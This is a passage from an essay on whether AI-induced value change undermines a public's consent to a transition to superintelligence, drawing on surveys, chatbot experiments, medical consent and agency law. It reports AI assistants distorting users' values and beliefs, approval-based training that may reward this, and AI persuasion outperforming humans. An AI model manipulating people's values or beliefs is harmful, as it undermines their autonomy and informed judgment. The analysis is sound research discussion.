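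If the same holds for larger changes, people should be most resigned after an irreversible transition. They might approve less of a transition they could still undo, but answer more honestly.

### How fast a public's values change

German reunification was a much larger change than a toll. East Germans had lived under communism for about forty years when they suddenly came under West German institutions in 1990. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked Germans whether the state or individuals should be responsible for people's financial security, for instance in illness, old age or unemployment. East Germans were more likely to choose the state, even after the economists accounted for income and other economic interests. The gap was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

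Between the two surveys, the East Germans moved towards the West German view. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attributed about a third of this shift to older people dying and younger ones growing up, and about two thirds to people changing their views. They calculated that at that rate the difference would disappear in one to two generations.

This is better evidence than any toll could provide that institutions shape what people want, but it has weaknesses. Communism may not have caused the whole gap, because East and West Germany already differed in some ways before 1945, and millions of people moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Some of the later change in views could be learning, because a person who has seen how private pensions work may trust them more while caring just as much about old people. The survey questions were also about what the state should do, not whether reunification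 had been right. The answers therefore support the first half of the worry about transitions, that a change of system changes values, but not the second half, that people approve of the new system because their values have changed.

The German figures also suggest how long researchers might have to wait to see a change in values. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If AI changes values as slowly as capitalism changed East Germans' values, surveys in 2026 would have found only the beginning of even a large change.

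### Value change in conversations with AI

Researchers have begun to examine people's conversations with AI for effects on values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation. In a check against human raters, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one step of the human's on a four-step scale.

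The researchers also looked for the potential for "value judgment distortion", which arises when people hand their moral judgments over to the AI. In a typical case, someone describes a partner's behaviour, asks whether it is abusive and whether she was wrong to complain, and accepts the verdict. Anthropic's summary of the research puts the severe form at about 1 in 2,100 conversations and the mild form at about 1 in 70. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe cases daily. The broader potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions was concentrated in personal matters. It was at least moderate in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

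These figures count conversations that could distort someone's values. In the December sample, the researchers detected no cases of actual distortion. This offers limited reassurance, because they counted a case only if a person took up a value from the AI and then expressed regret or discomfort about it in the same conversation. If she had thought about the AI's view and felt that it now represented her own values, they classed the change as genuine moral learning.

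The distinction is sensible, since people do learn from arguments, and a rule that treated every change of mind as damage would be useless. But the method can't detect a distortion that the person later endorses, which is the kind of change at issue in a transition. If an AI talked a man out of caring about his friends and he was pleased with the result, the method would record either moral learning or nothing.

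Sharma and colleagues could be stricter about beliefs than about values. They counted someone's sense of reality as actually distorted if the AI had led her to believe something false, whether or not she regretted it, and found this in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. Most of those people went on believing what the AI had told them. The researchers could include these contented people because they could judge beliefs against the facts, regardless of how the person felt. They had no such standard for values, so they relied on regret. Counting contented people with distorted values would first require an account of which value changes are legitimate.

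Sharma and colleagues interpret the null result cautiously, because people may regret a conversation and never return to say so, or may lose themselves gradually and notice only years later. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Some of these evidently contained actual value distortion, because the paper gives an approval rate for such conversations. That rate was well below average, as one would expect when regret is part of the definition.

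Conversations that only had the potential to distort values received more approval than average, as did conversations in which people had come to believe something false. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Still, they tended to approve of the exchanges that most concerned the researchers, and this approval didn't take a generation to appear. Developers often train their models on this kind of approval, so they may be accidentally rewarding the behaviour that concerned the researchers.

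In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have grown more willing to let AI judge for them, or different sorts of people may have given ratings in 2025, and the researchers can't separate the two explanations. Generational replacement creates a similar problem over a longer period.

### A shift that lasted minutes

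Unlike a study of existing conversations, an experiment can show what a conversation causes. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice about three real dilemmas, one after another. In one, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written passage that set out its considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything, and these didn't name any values.

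After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people who cared about different things and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how much weight each participant gave to personal concerns, such as success and freedom, compared with social ones, such as security and caring for others. They had registered their plan in advance.

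All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points more towards personal concerns than the group that read the passage. The differences, 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, are roughly what psychologists achieve when they try to change people's values. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Participants didn't report caring much less about other people.

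By the end of the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. Rahman and colleagues compare the effect to a magnet briefly pulling a compass needle aside. The conversations had probably drawn people's attention to some considerations. Extra thinking could also have caused the shift, since talking to a chatbot took about four minutes longer than reading the passage.

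If people voted on a new AI system straight after discussing it with a chatbot, a shift of this kind could affect the result. But it wouldn't be evidence that their values had changed in the sense that matters here, because it would come right after a conversation about the subject, unlike the preference for a generous state found among East Germans in 1997.

Some effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to shift moral judgments affected those judgments for two weeks. They also cite an experiment without AI, in which a half-hour exercise to make people care more about others still had an effect after four weeks. Both interventions were intended to change people in a particular direction.

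### Persuasion by AI

AI also seems unusually good at changing people's minds when it tries to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that more than a third of a conversation's effect on people's political opinions remained a month later.

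A donation is more convincing evidence than a questionnaire answer, but it doesn't show that the donor's values have changed. A good canvasser usually appeals to something the donor already cares about, such as sick children, and explains how a donation would help them. AI could raise approval of a transition in the same way, by giving people reasons based on values they already have. If those reasons were true, people would have learned something, although they might not like having learned it from a system with a stake in the answer. If the reasons were false, approval would depend on a mistake and might fall once people found out.

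The result matters more for anyone who plans to judge a choice by whether people later approve of it. A company with a system more persuasive than champion debaters might be able to raise approval of that system without improving anyone's life or waiting for values to change. Researchers would then need to know what people had heard and from whom, as well as what they believed.

### How much people change anyway

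To attribute a change in someone's moral views to AI, we need to know how much those views change when nothing in particular has happened. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2026 study, provides a baseline. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past drinking. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, in a changed order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The researchers analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

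When people faced the same choice again, they changed their answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. They did so less often when almost everything favoured one patient than when four considerations favoured each. The researchers also fitted a simple model of how each person was deciding in each session, and each person's models differed more as the time between sessions grew. Some participants seem to have simplified their approach by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others varied in ways that tiredness or wandering attention could explain.

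If a survey asked people a hard moral question before and after a year of using an AI adviser, and 15 per cent of them changed their answers, the adviser might have had no effect. The direction of the changes helps to separate noise from influence. If answers merely fluctuate, about as many people should move one way as the other, and the average will stay the same. In a sample of 1,000, 75 people moving each way would look like noise. If 130 moved towards relying on the adviser and 20 moved away, something probably influenced them.

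The kidney study lasted two weeks, covered one topic and included only people willing to keep coming back. It can't provide the normal rate of change over twenty years, which is presumably higher because people marry, fall ill and grow old. To measure AI's effect on values over that time, researchers need a comparison group with little exposure to AI throughout the period.

### From a conversation to a generation

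The evidence does not come close to showing that AI has changed a public's values, or that such a change has made people approve of AI. Rahman and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring values themselves, but its effect disappeared before people finished the session. The effects that lasted weeks were on particular opinions and judgments or followed a deliberate attempt to change people. None of the studies measured whether people approved of the spread of AI. They also examined individuals one at a time, whereas a public's values depend on what parents teach, what friends admire and what schools reward.

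There could still be a small lasting effect. Suppose a conversation shifts someone by 0.4 points and 99 per cent of the shift wears off, leaving 0.004. An experiment with 50 people in each group could not detect a shift that small. But if she had one such conversation a day and the remaining shifts added up, she would have moved by almost 1.5 points after a year, which is a large change on a six-point scale. Real people have surely not changed that much, so either less of each shift remains or the shifts don't fully add up. People may get used to a chatbot's emphasis and stop responding to it, or different conversations may push in different directions and cancel out. Nobody knows which of these explanations is right, because nobody has followed the same people for long enough.

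Surveys of AI users can't settle the matter either, because early adopters may already have held different values from everyone else.

### A study that would close the gap

A better study would begin before its participants had much experience of AI. Researchers would ask a large sample of adults what they value, using a standard questionnaire and difficult choices like those in the kidney study. They would also ask what people expect AI to do, whether they approve of it, and which of several fully described futures they would prefer. They would ask every question twice, a few weeks apart, to measure how much each person's answers normally vary.

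Next, researchers would need a comparison group that used AI less for reasons unrelated to its members' values. The best way to create one would be by lottery. For example, a government that planned to give every household an AI adviser could randomly choose which towns received them first and which had to wait five years. If nobody would agree to that, researchers could offer free access and training to a random half of the participants. They would then compare everyone who got the offer, including those who turned it down, with everyone who didn't, so that enthusiasts couldn't select themselves into one group.

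Suppose that at the start 70 per cent of each group say they would rather make an important decision themselves than leave it to a reliable machine. Ten years later the figure is 50 per cent in the group with advisers and 65 per cent in the comparison group. Without advisers, the first group's figure would probably have fallen by 5 points too, so the advisers account for the other 15 points of its 20-point fall. If approval of AI had also risen by 25 points in the group with advisers and 5 points in the comparison group, the advisers would account for 20 points of the 25-point rise.

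That still wouldn't show that people approved because their values had changed, since the same good experience could have caused both. Researchers would have to check which change came first. If people usually stopped wanting to decide for themselves a year or two before they became more approving, changed values would be the better explanation. If they first found that the advisers gave good advice, then approved, and only later lost interest in deciding, learning would explain the approval, and the change in values would be a consequence. Asking people to choose between described futures would also help. Someone who rejects the future with advisers at forty but chooses it at fifty, having been told both times exactly how good the advice would be, hasn't just learned that the advice is good.

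To test for resignation, the researchers could offer some participants a paid and easy way to live without the advisers for several months, and see whether the offer alone lowered their approval. To measure replacement, they would add a new group of eighteen-year-olds every few years. Participants should complete the questionnaires where no AI can write their answers, and on days when they haven't talked to one, because of the short-lived shifts that Rahman and colleagues found.

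Such a study would have to be large. To have a good chance of detecting a lasting shift of 0.1 standard deviations, about a quarter of the immediate shifts in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups at the end. If 5 per cent of the remaining participants dropped out every year for twenty years, each group would have to start with nearly 4,500. The dropout rate may be higher than that. In the kidney study, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions over two weeks. Assigning whole towns at random, rather than individuals, would require even more people, because neighbours influence one another.

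The comparison group would also become less useful as AI spread. People in a town without advisers would still watch films, apply for jobs and vote in a country that AI was changing, and their children might pick up new values from cousins in the next town. The study would then underestimate the effect, since part of the effect would appear in both groups. After superintelligence arrives, there might be no group left with less exposure to AI. Researchers therefore need to ask people in 2026 what they value, even if better questions are written later, because those answers can't be collected afterwards.

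## What informed consent and later ratification could require

Researchers could use records of what people valued in 2026 to measure how far a transition had changed those values, but the records wouldn't settle whether anyone had the right to change them. Doctors and courts already have rules about when permission counts, and doctors have recently had to apply theirs to a treatment that may change what the patient values.

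### Consent to a treatment that may change the patient

In psychedelic-assisted therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, as part of psychotherapy. Researchers are testing it as a treatment for depression, anxiety and addiction. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, lists the usual parts of informed consent. The patient must be competent to decide, the doctor must disclose the relevant facts, the patient must understand them, nobody may force her, and she must agree.

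Jacobs thinks psychedelics complicate informed consent mainly by making it harder for patients to understand what they are agreeing to. Patients often find the experience impossible to describe, and some come out of it with different values. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18 per cent of participants reported welcome changes in their values and 5 per cent reported changes for the worse. Jacobs also discusses a trial for smokers who averaged 18 cigarettes a day and seven previous attempts to quit. They had volunteered because they badly wanted to stop smoking, but those who did quit often said later that quitting was one of the least important effects of the study.

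Jacobs says consent is meant both to prevent doctors from treating people without permission and to help patients choose treatments that suit their values. Other ethicists have proposed an enhanced process for psychedelics, in which clinicians warn patients that they may, for example, become more spiritual, and introduce them to former patients. Jacobs thinks this gives patients enough understanding to permit the treatment, but not enough to know whether it will suit them, because they may end up judging it by different values. He compares the decision to getting married, a leap of faith that people can take freely without knowing how it will turn out. He would allow the therapy, but would prefer to call the patient's agreement something like a "reflective commitment".

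If he is right, a public could validly permit a transition without knowing whether it would like the result. Voters would still have to know that the transition might change their values, and roughly how. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum told PsychiatryOnline that the prospect of lasting changes to personality or values may excite some patients and terrify others, and that all patients should hear about it in advance. *Unique Ethical Concerns with Informed Consent for Psychedelics*, by Mason Marks and colleagues, recommends role play, simulations and open-ended quizzes to check what patients have understood. Pollsters could give similar quizzes to a sample of voters.

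Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that some patients can give informed consent in the full sense without imagining the experience, if their present condition is bad enough and the evidence for the treatment is good enough. He contrasts them with one of Paul's examples, a saxophonist blind from birth who has built his life around sound and is considering surgery that would let him see. The saxophonist may lose a life he loves, whereas a severely depressed patient wants her outlook to change. A meta-analysis found that 57 per cent of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45 per cent went into remission, though Villiger calls such figures preliminary. He also doubts that most smokers are badly enough off for his argument to apply to them.

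By this standard, a fairly contented public is more like the saxophonist than the depressed patient. Some of its members, such as people with incurable diseases, may be in the patient's position. They could give informed consent for themselves if there were good evidence that superintelligence would help them, but they couldn't give it for people in the saxophonist's position.

*Transient or transformative?* (2026) argues that the drug usually only begins the change, and that a lasting transformation requires the patient to work on it afterwards, while sober. Her earlier consent then matters less, because she also has a say in who she becomes. A public might have a similar say if people could spend time away from superintelligence and think about how it had changed them. That might never be possible if it ran their hospitals and power grids.

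### What the law of agency requires

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, as an attorney acts for a client. If the agent acts without authority, the principal may ratify the act afterwards, and the law then treats it as if she had authorised it from the start. The main American statement of these rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Its Reporter, the law professor Deborah DeMott, writes in her article *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and have legal capacity when she ratifies, and must have existed when the agent acted.

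The rule about knowledge also requires her to know what she is approving. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which a man was hurt in a car accident and his attorney settled the claim for $25,000 without his permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The man recovered the same amount from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking the money. The court held that this didn't clearly follow, because nothing he had signed linked the payment to approval of the settlement. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, likewise requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events.

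Using a medicine that superintelligence discovered doesn't amount to approving of building superintelligence. DeMott notes that a court may infer consent when a principal receives a benefit from the agent's act and keeps it. But someone born after the transition never had a chance to hand the medicine back, and refusing it now wouldn't undo anything. Making the best of a bad situation also doesn't excuse the person who caused it. For example, if an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can claim the money from the bankrupt estate without releasing the agent from liability.

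In the United States, a woman of eighteen may ratify what an agent did for her when she was sixteen, but English law requires her to have had capacity both when the agent acted and when she ratifies. The rule that the principal must exist when the agent acts matters most for companies. People setting up a company sometimes sign contracts on its behalf before it exists, and the company can't ratify those contracts later. American courts generally let it adopt them, which makes them binding from then on but doesn't supply the authority that was missing when they were signed. People born after a transition are in the company's position. They can accept the world they live in and decide how it should continue, but they can't authorise an act that took place before they were born.

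Adults who lived through the transition can meet all three requirements, and their approval may still be suspect. A stockbroker who buys shares without authority doesn't usually change what his client wants from her money, so the rules of ratification don't test whether the act produced the wish to approve it. The drugged woman could meet all three requirements if she knew exactly what the man had put in her drink and was still legally competent.

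### Rousseau's lawgiver

Political theorists have long known a version of this problem in which an act creates the people who are supposed to authorise it. In Book II, chapter 7 of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau asks how a new people could adopt good laws. People would need a sense of the common good to see that the laws were worth the sacrifices they require, but they acquire that sense by living under good laws.

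Rousseau's solution is a lawgiver, an outsider who drafts laws intended to change human nature. He has no power to impose them, because only the people's free vote can make them binding. Since the people can't yet follow his reasons, he tells them that the laws come from the gods. This falls far short of medical standards for informed consent, because the people agree freely to something they don't understand, based on a story the lawgiver invented. Rousseau also says that finding the best laws would take a superior intelligence that knew all human passions and felt none of them. He saw this as a reason why lawgivers are so rare, but several companies now hope to build such an intelligence.

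The political theorist Bonnie Honig argues in *Between Decision and Deliberation* (2007) that the paradox doesn't end with the founding. Children are born every day, immigrants arrive, and citizens disagree about what their institutions are for. A people is therefore always being formed by the laws it is supposed to authorise. It also has to decide for itself whether a would-be lawgiver is genuine or a charlatan, and may get this wrong. Honig doesn't think theorists can solve the paradox, and wants democracies to live with it by keeping such questions open to dispute.

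Honig had earlier criticised Jürgen Habermas for suggesting that later generations could resolve a similar paradox by continuing a constitution's project and correcting its mistakes. She argued that this takes their agreement too much for granted. The same objection would apply to a company that expected the later public to thank it for superintelligence.

If Honig is right, the institutions a public lives under always shape its consent, and it would be unfair to demand consent free of that influence only for superintelligence. But her answer depends on people continuing to disagree. A child born under the US Constitution grows up among people who argue about it, and may side with its critics. If a transition to superintelligence moved everyone's values in the same direction, a child born after it might find no critics to side with.

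### Approval both before and after

These models suggest several conditions a public could set before accepting that anyone had authority to build superintelligence. The most obvious is to ask people twice, once before the transition and once after they have lived with it, and to require a yes both times. Jacobs reports that some underground psychedelic practitioners do this with touch, asking the patient's permission before she takes the drug and again while it is working. Because the drug makes people suggestible, it seems right that her second answer can withdraw permission but can't grant permission she didn't give beforehand.

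Requiring both publics to approve the change satisfies people who think only the earlier public can consent, and it gives the later public a veto. Those who think the later public alone should judge would object that the earlier public could reject a way of life the later public would have loved. Those who want to weigh both publics' values would object that the two votes record only which life people prefer. They would say the test fails in Pettigrew's case of a man who prefers parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, even though his life gets much worse.

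The second vote also comes too late to prevent the change. A government could instead use a forecast of the result, but it would have to guard against the developers' interest in a favourable forecast.

### Consent to a procedure and to limits on change

A public that can't foresee the outcome might still judge the rules for reaching it. It could vote on who decides at each stage, what developers must disclose, and which changes to people's values to forbid. Patients already consent within limits. A woman who agrees to one operation hasn't agreed to let the surgeon also remove her appendix if he finds it infected.

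Agency law has a useful rule about how specific such permission must be. A principal can agree in advance to acts that would otherwise be disloyal, such as her agent buying from himself. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires her consent to cover either a particular act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent must also act in good faith and disclose the material facts. Permission for AI companies to "influence values" would be too vague. Allowing a system to teach people who ask to learn, but not to make them more attached to the system, would come closer to meeting the rule.

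*Endogenous preferences*, a paper on constitutional economics, argues that people whose preferences change need both the freedom to satisfy those preferences as they evolve and the freedom to reflect critically on them and on their surroundings. Limits on value change could protect the freedom to reflect, for instance by forbidding systems that leave people unable to make hard decisions without help.

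This requirement suits the view that how values change is decisive, and it respects the earlier public's right to refuse. It also partly satisfies people who want a standard that neither public's approval can alter. But the earlier public would write the limits and might build its own prejudices into them. Limits are also hard to enforce when researchers can barely measure AI's influence on values.

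People would also have to consent to whoever runs the procedure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty under which an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern a worldwide halt. Their reason is that these two countries have the most power over AI. This may be the only workable arrangement, but a Kenyan could fairly say that she had not agreed to let the United States and China decide when to lift the halt.

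### Gradual exposure

A transition could also go ahead in stages, with a few towns or volunteers trying each one first. People who had watched the results but whose values had not yet changed much would decide whether to continue. Villiger points out that ordinary psychotherapy changes people over months or years, so patients can reconsider after each part and stop, whereas a single psychedelic session can have major effects that are hard to reverse. He also wants researchers to relax the strict conditions of clinical trials gradually, and to stop once the benefits no longer clearly outweigh the risks.

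For this to work with AI, someone must be able to hold the technology at one stage. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training any new system with more than a trillion trillion calculations. A public could in principle live with the systems this limit allows before deciding whether to raise it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms would make systems trained within the limit more capable over time, so their treaty would also restrict some research.

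Gradual exposure gives the earlier public better evidence and still lets it decide. It also partly satisfies people who care how values change, because a slow change is easier to notice and resist. People who have taken part in a stage know more about it than anyone else, though, and may resent leaving the decision to those who only watched. There will also be fewer people who haven't changed much as AI spreads.

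People may be unable to understand some changes until it is too late to refuse them freely. Jacobs quotes Elyn Saks and Shahrokh Golshan, who write that a patient cannot understand the intense attachment she forms to her psychoanalyst until she feels it, and that by then she is too caught up in it to consent or decline freely. They compare this to a religious conversion, after which the convert no longer wants to go back. Superintelligence might also not arrive gradually if a system that could improve itself passed through several stages in a few weeks.

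### A less exposed group as a comparison judge

If some communities went on living without superintelligence, they could serve as a kind of jury. Their members would visit the rest of the world, question the people there, read independent accounts, and then give a nonbinding opinion of the transition. This would show whether well-informed people with something like the old values could see why the later public approved.

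Such a jury would answer a question raised in UCSF's *Ethics of Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy*. Clinicians report that patients whose basic beliefs have shifted tend to like their new beliefs, and the article asks how the patients' earlier selves would have seen the change. Clinicians can't ask those earlier selves, so the best substitute is someone similar who never took the drug.

This would help people who care how values change and people who want to weigh both publics' values, because someone could still report what the old life is like. But a jury's approval isn't consent from the earlier public, and the later public might see no reason to defer to people who have never lived as it does.

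The jury wouldn't be neutral either. Sunstein (1993) argues in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* that people often value something more because the law gave it to them, and that no one can identify the preferences they would have without any law. A community with a legal right to live without superintelligence may value the old life partly because it is theirs. Most of its members would also have disliked the new life enough to stay out, so their objections might be no more typical than the enthusiasm of early adopters.

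Adults could volunteer for such a community, but their children couldn't. If a girl there died of a disease that doctors elsewhere could cure, she would have died partly so that other people could have a comparison. Letting families leave whenever they liked would be fairer, though the community might then empty within a generation.

### Ratification with independent information and a real chance to refuse

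The later public could also ratify the transition if it had independent information and could effectively refuse. It would need to know what the developers had known about the risks, what the alternatives had been, and how its own values had changed, and it would need to learn this from people and records that neither the developers nor their systems controlled. Refusal is effective only if it would change what happens and people could bear the consequences. If people could not get food or medical care without superintelligence, their approval would show only that they needed those things.

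Corporate law applies similar conditions when shareholders approve something their directors had no right to do. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes the standard as full disclosure followed by "knowing and uncoerced assent". In 2017 a Delaware court considered a shareholder vote to sell the software company Saba. Regulators had revoked the registration of Saba's shares after it failed to correct its accounts, so shareholders who voted no could expect to be left with shares that were very hard to sell. The judge let a lawsuit over the sale continue, partly because the shareholders might not have been free to refuse. Although nobody had threatened them, the company's own failure had made the alternative to the sale unattractive. A developer might similarly make refusal unattractive by letting hospital staff forget how to work without its system.

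Independent information wouldn't be enough by itself. *Endogenous preferences* criticises economists who rely on it too heavily, and argues that people also need the inner capacity to use it. Citizens who had let AI advisers make every hard decision might have access to excellent information but no practice in weighing it.

The timing of a request for ratification also matters. DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see how the market moves before deciding. In a transition, the developer might wait instead, and ask the public only once its values had changed enough for it to approve.

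This requirement satisfies a careful version of the view that the later public should judge. It also gives people who care about how values change much of what they want. It does not satisfy those who think permission must come first, though they could accept it as a decision about what happens next.

### The requirements in two numerical examples

In the original example, the rating of life without the transition falls from 60 to 20, and the rating of life with it rises from 40 to 80. In the unhappy-either-way case, the first rating rises from 40 to 80 and the second falls from 60 to 20. To see what happens partway through, suppose that the ratings move steadily, that all of the movement is a change of values, and that the limit on value change forbids any rating to move by more than 10 points.

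| Requirement | Original example | Unhappy-either-way case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before and after | Fails the first vote | Passes the first vote, fails the second |
| Procedure with a 10-point limit | Stops a quarter of the way, if the public accepts the procedure at all | Stops a quarter of the way |
| Gradual exposure | Never starts | Continues to the end |
| Comparison judge | The group disapproves, the later public approves | The group approves, the later public disapproves |
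| Ratification | The later public ratifies | The later public refuses |

The 10-point limit stops both transitions just as people come to rate the two lives equally. A limit of 15 would let the original ratings reach 45 and 55, reversing the public's preference. When both ratings move toward each other by the same amount, a limit prevents a reversal only if it is no more than half the initial gap. No real public could measure the gap that precisely. If the ratings moved because people were learning what the new life was like, the limit would also stop them from correcting a mistake.

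Gradual exposure works well in the original example, where people who haven't changed refuse the first step. In the unhappy-either-way case, people who haven't changed approve every step, so the transition continues despite the objections of those with experience, who want to stop once they have gone more than a quarter of the way. Requiring both groups to agree to each step would fix this. The original transition would still never start, and the unhappy-either-way transition would stop a quarter of the way through.

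That repair can still fail if the steps are attractive enough. Suppose the original public would refuse the whole transition but accepts the first few steps because each one cures a disease. If every step also moves the least exposed people a twentieth of the way towards the later public's values, they will rate the two lives equally after five steps and prefer to finish the transition after the sixth. Anyone checking that the deciders haven't changed much therefore has to compare them with the public at the start, not with the people who made the previous decision.

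The comparison group disagrees with the later public in both cases, so it can't settle either one. It might be more informative if its members learned something from their visits. If they came back caring about the same things as before, but now rated life in the new world 65 and their own 60, the original refusal would look like a bad guess about what life there was like.

Ratification gives the most worrying result in the original example. Even if the later public is fully informed and free to refuse, it will approve by 80 to 20, so a developer who ignored the earlier public's refusal would get what it wanted. In the unhappy-either-way case, the result depends on whether the later public can refuse. If it had no way out, and resignation lowered its rating of the old life by 35 points and raised its rating of the new one by 30, it would approve of the transition by 50 to 45, and no vote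 would show its refusal.

A third set of numbers reveals a problem only with the limit. Suppose the earlier public rates life without the transition at 40 and life with it at 60, and the later public rates them at 20 and 80. The transition passes both votes, every gradual step, the comparison group and ratification. A 10-point limit would still stop it halfway, even though nobody objects at any stage. The earlier public could avoid this by exempting changes it would welcome in advance, such as becoming fonder of something it already prefers.
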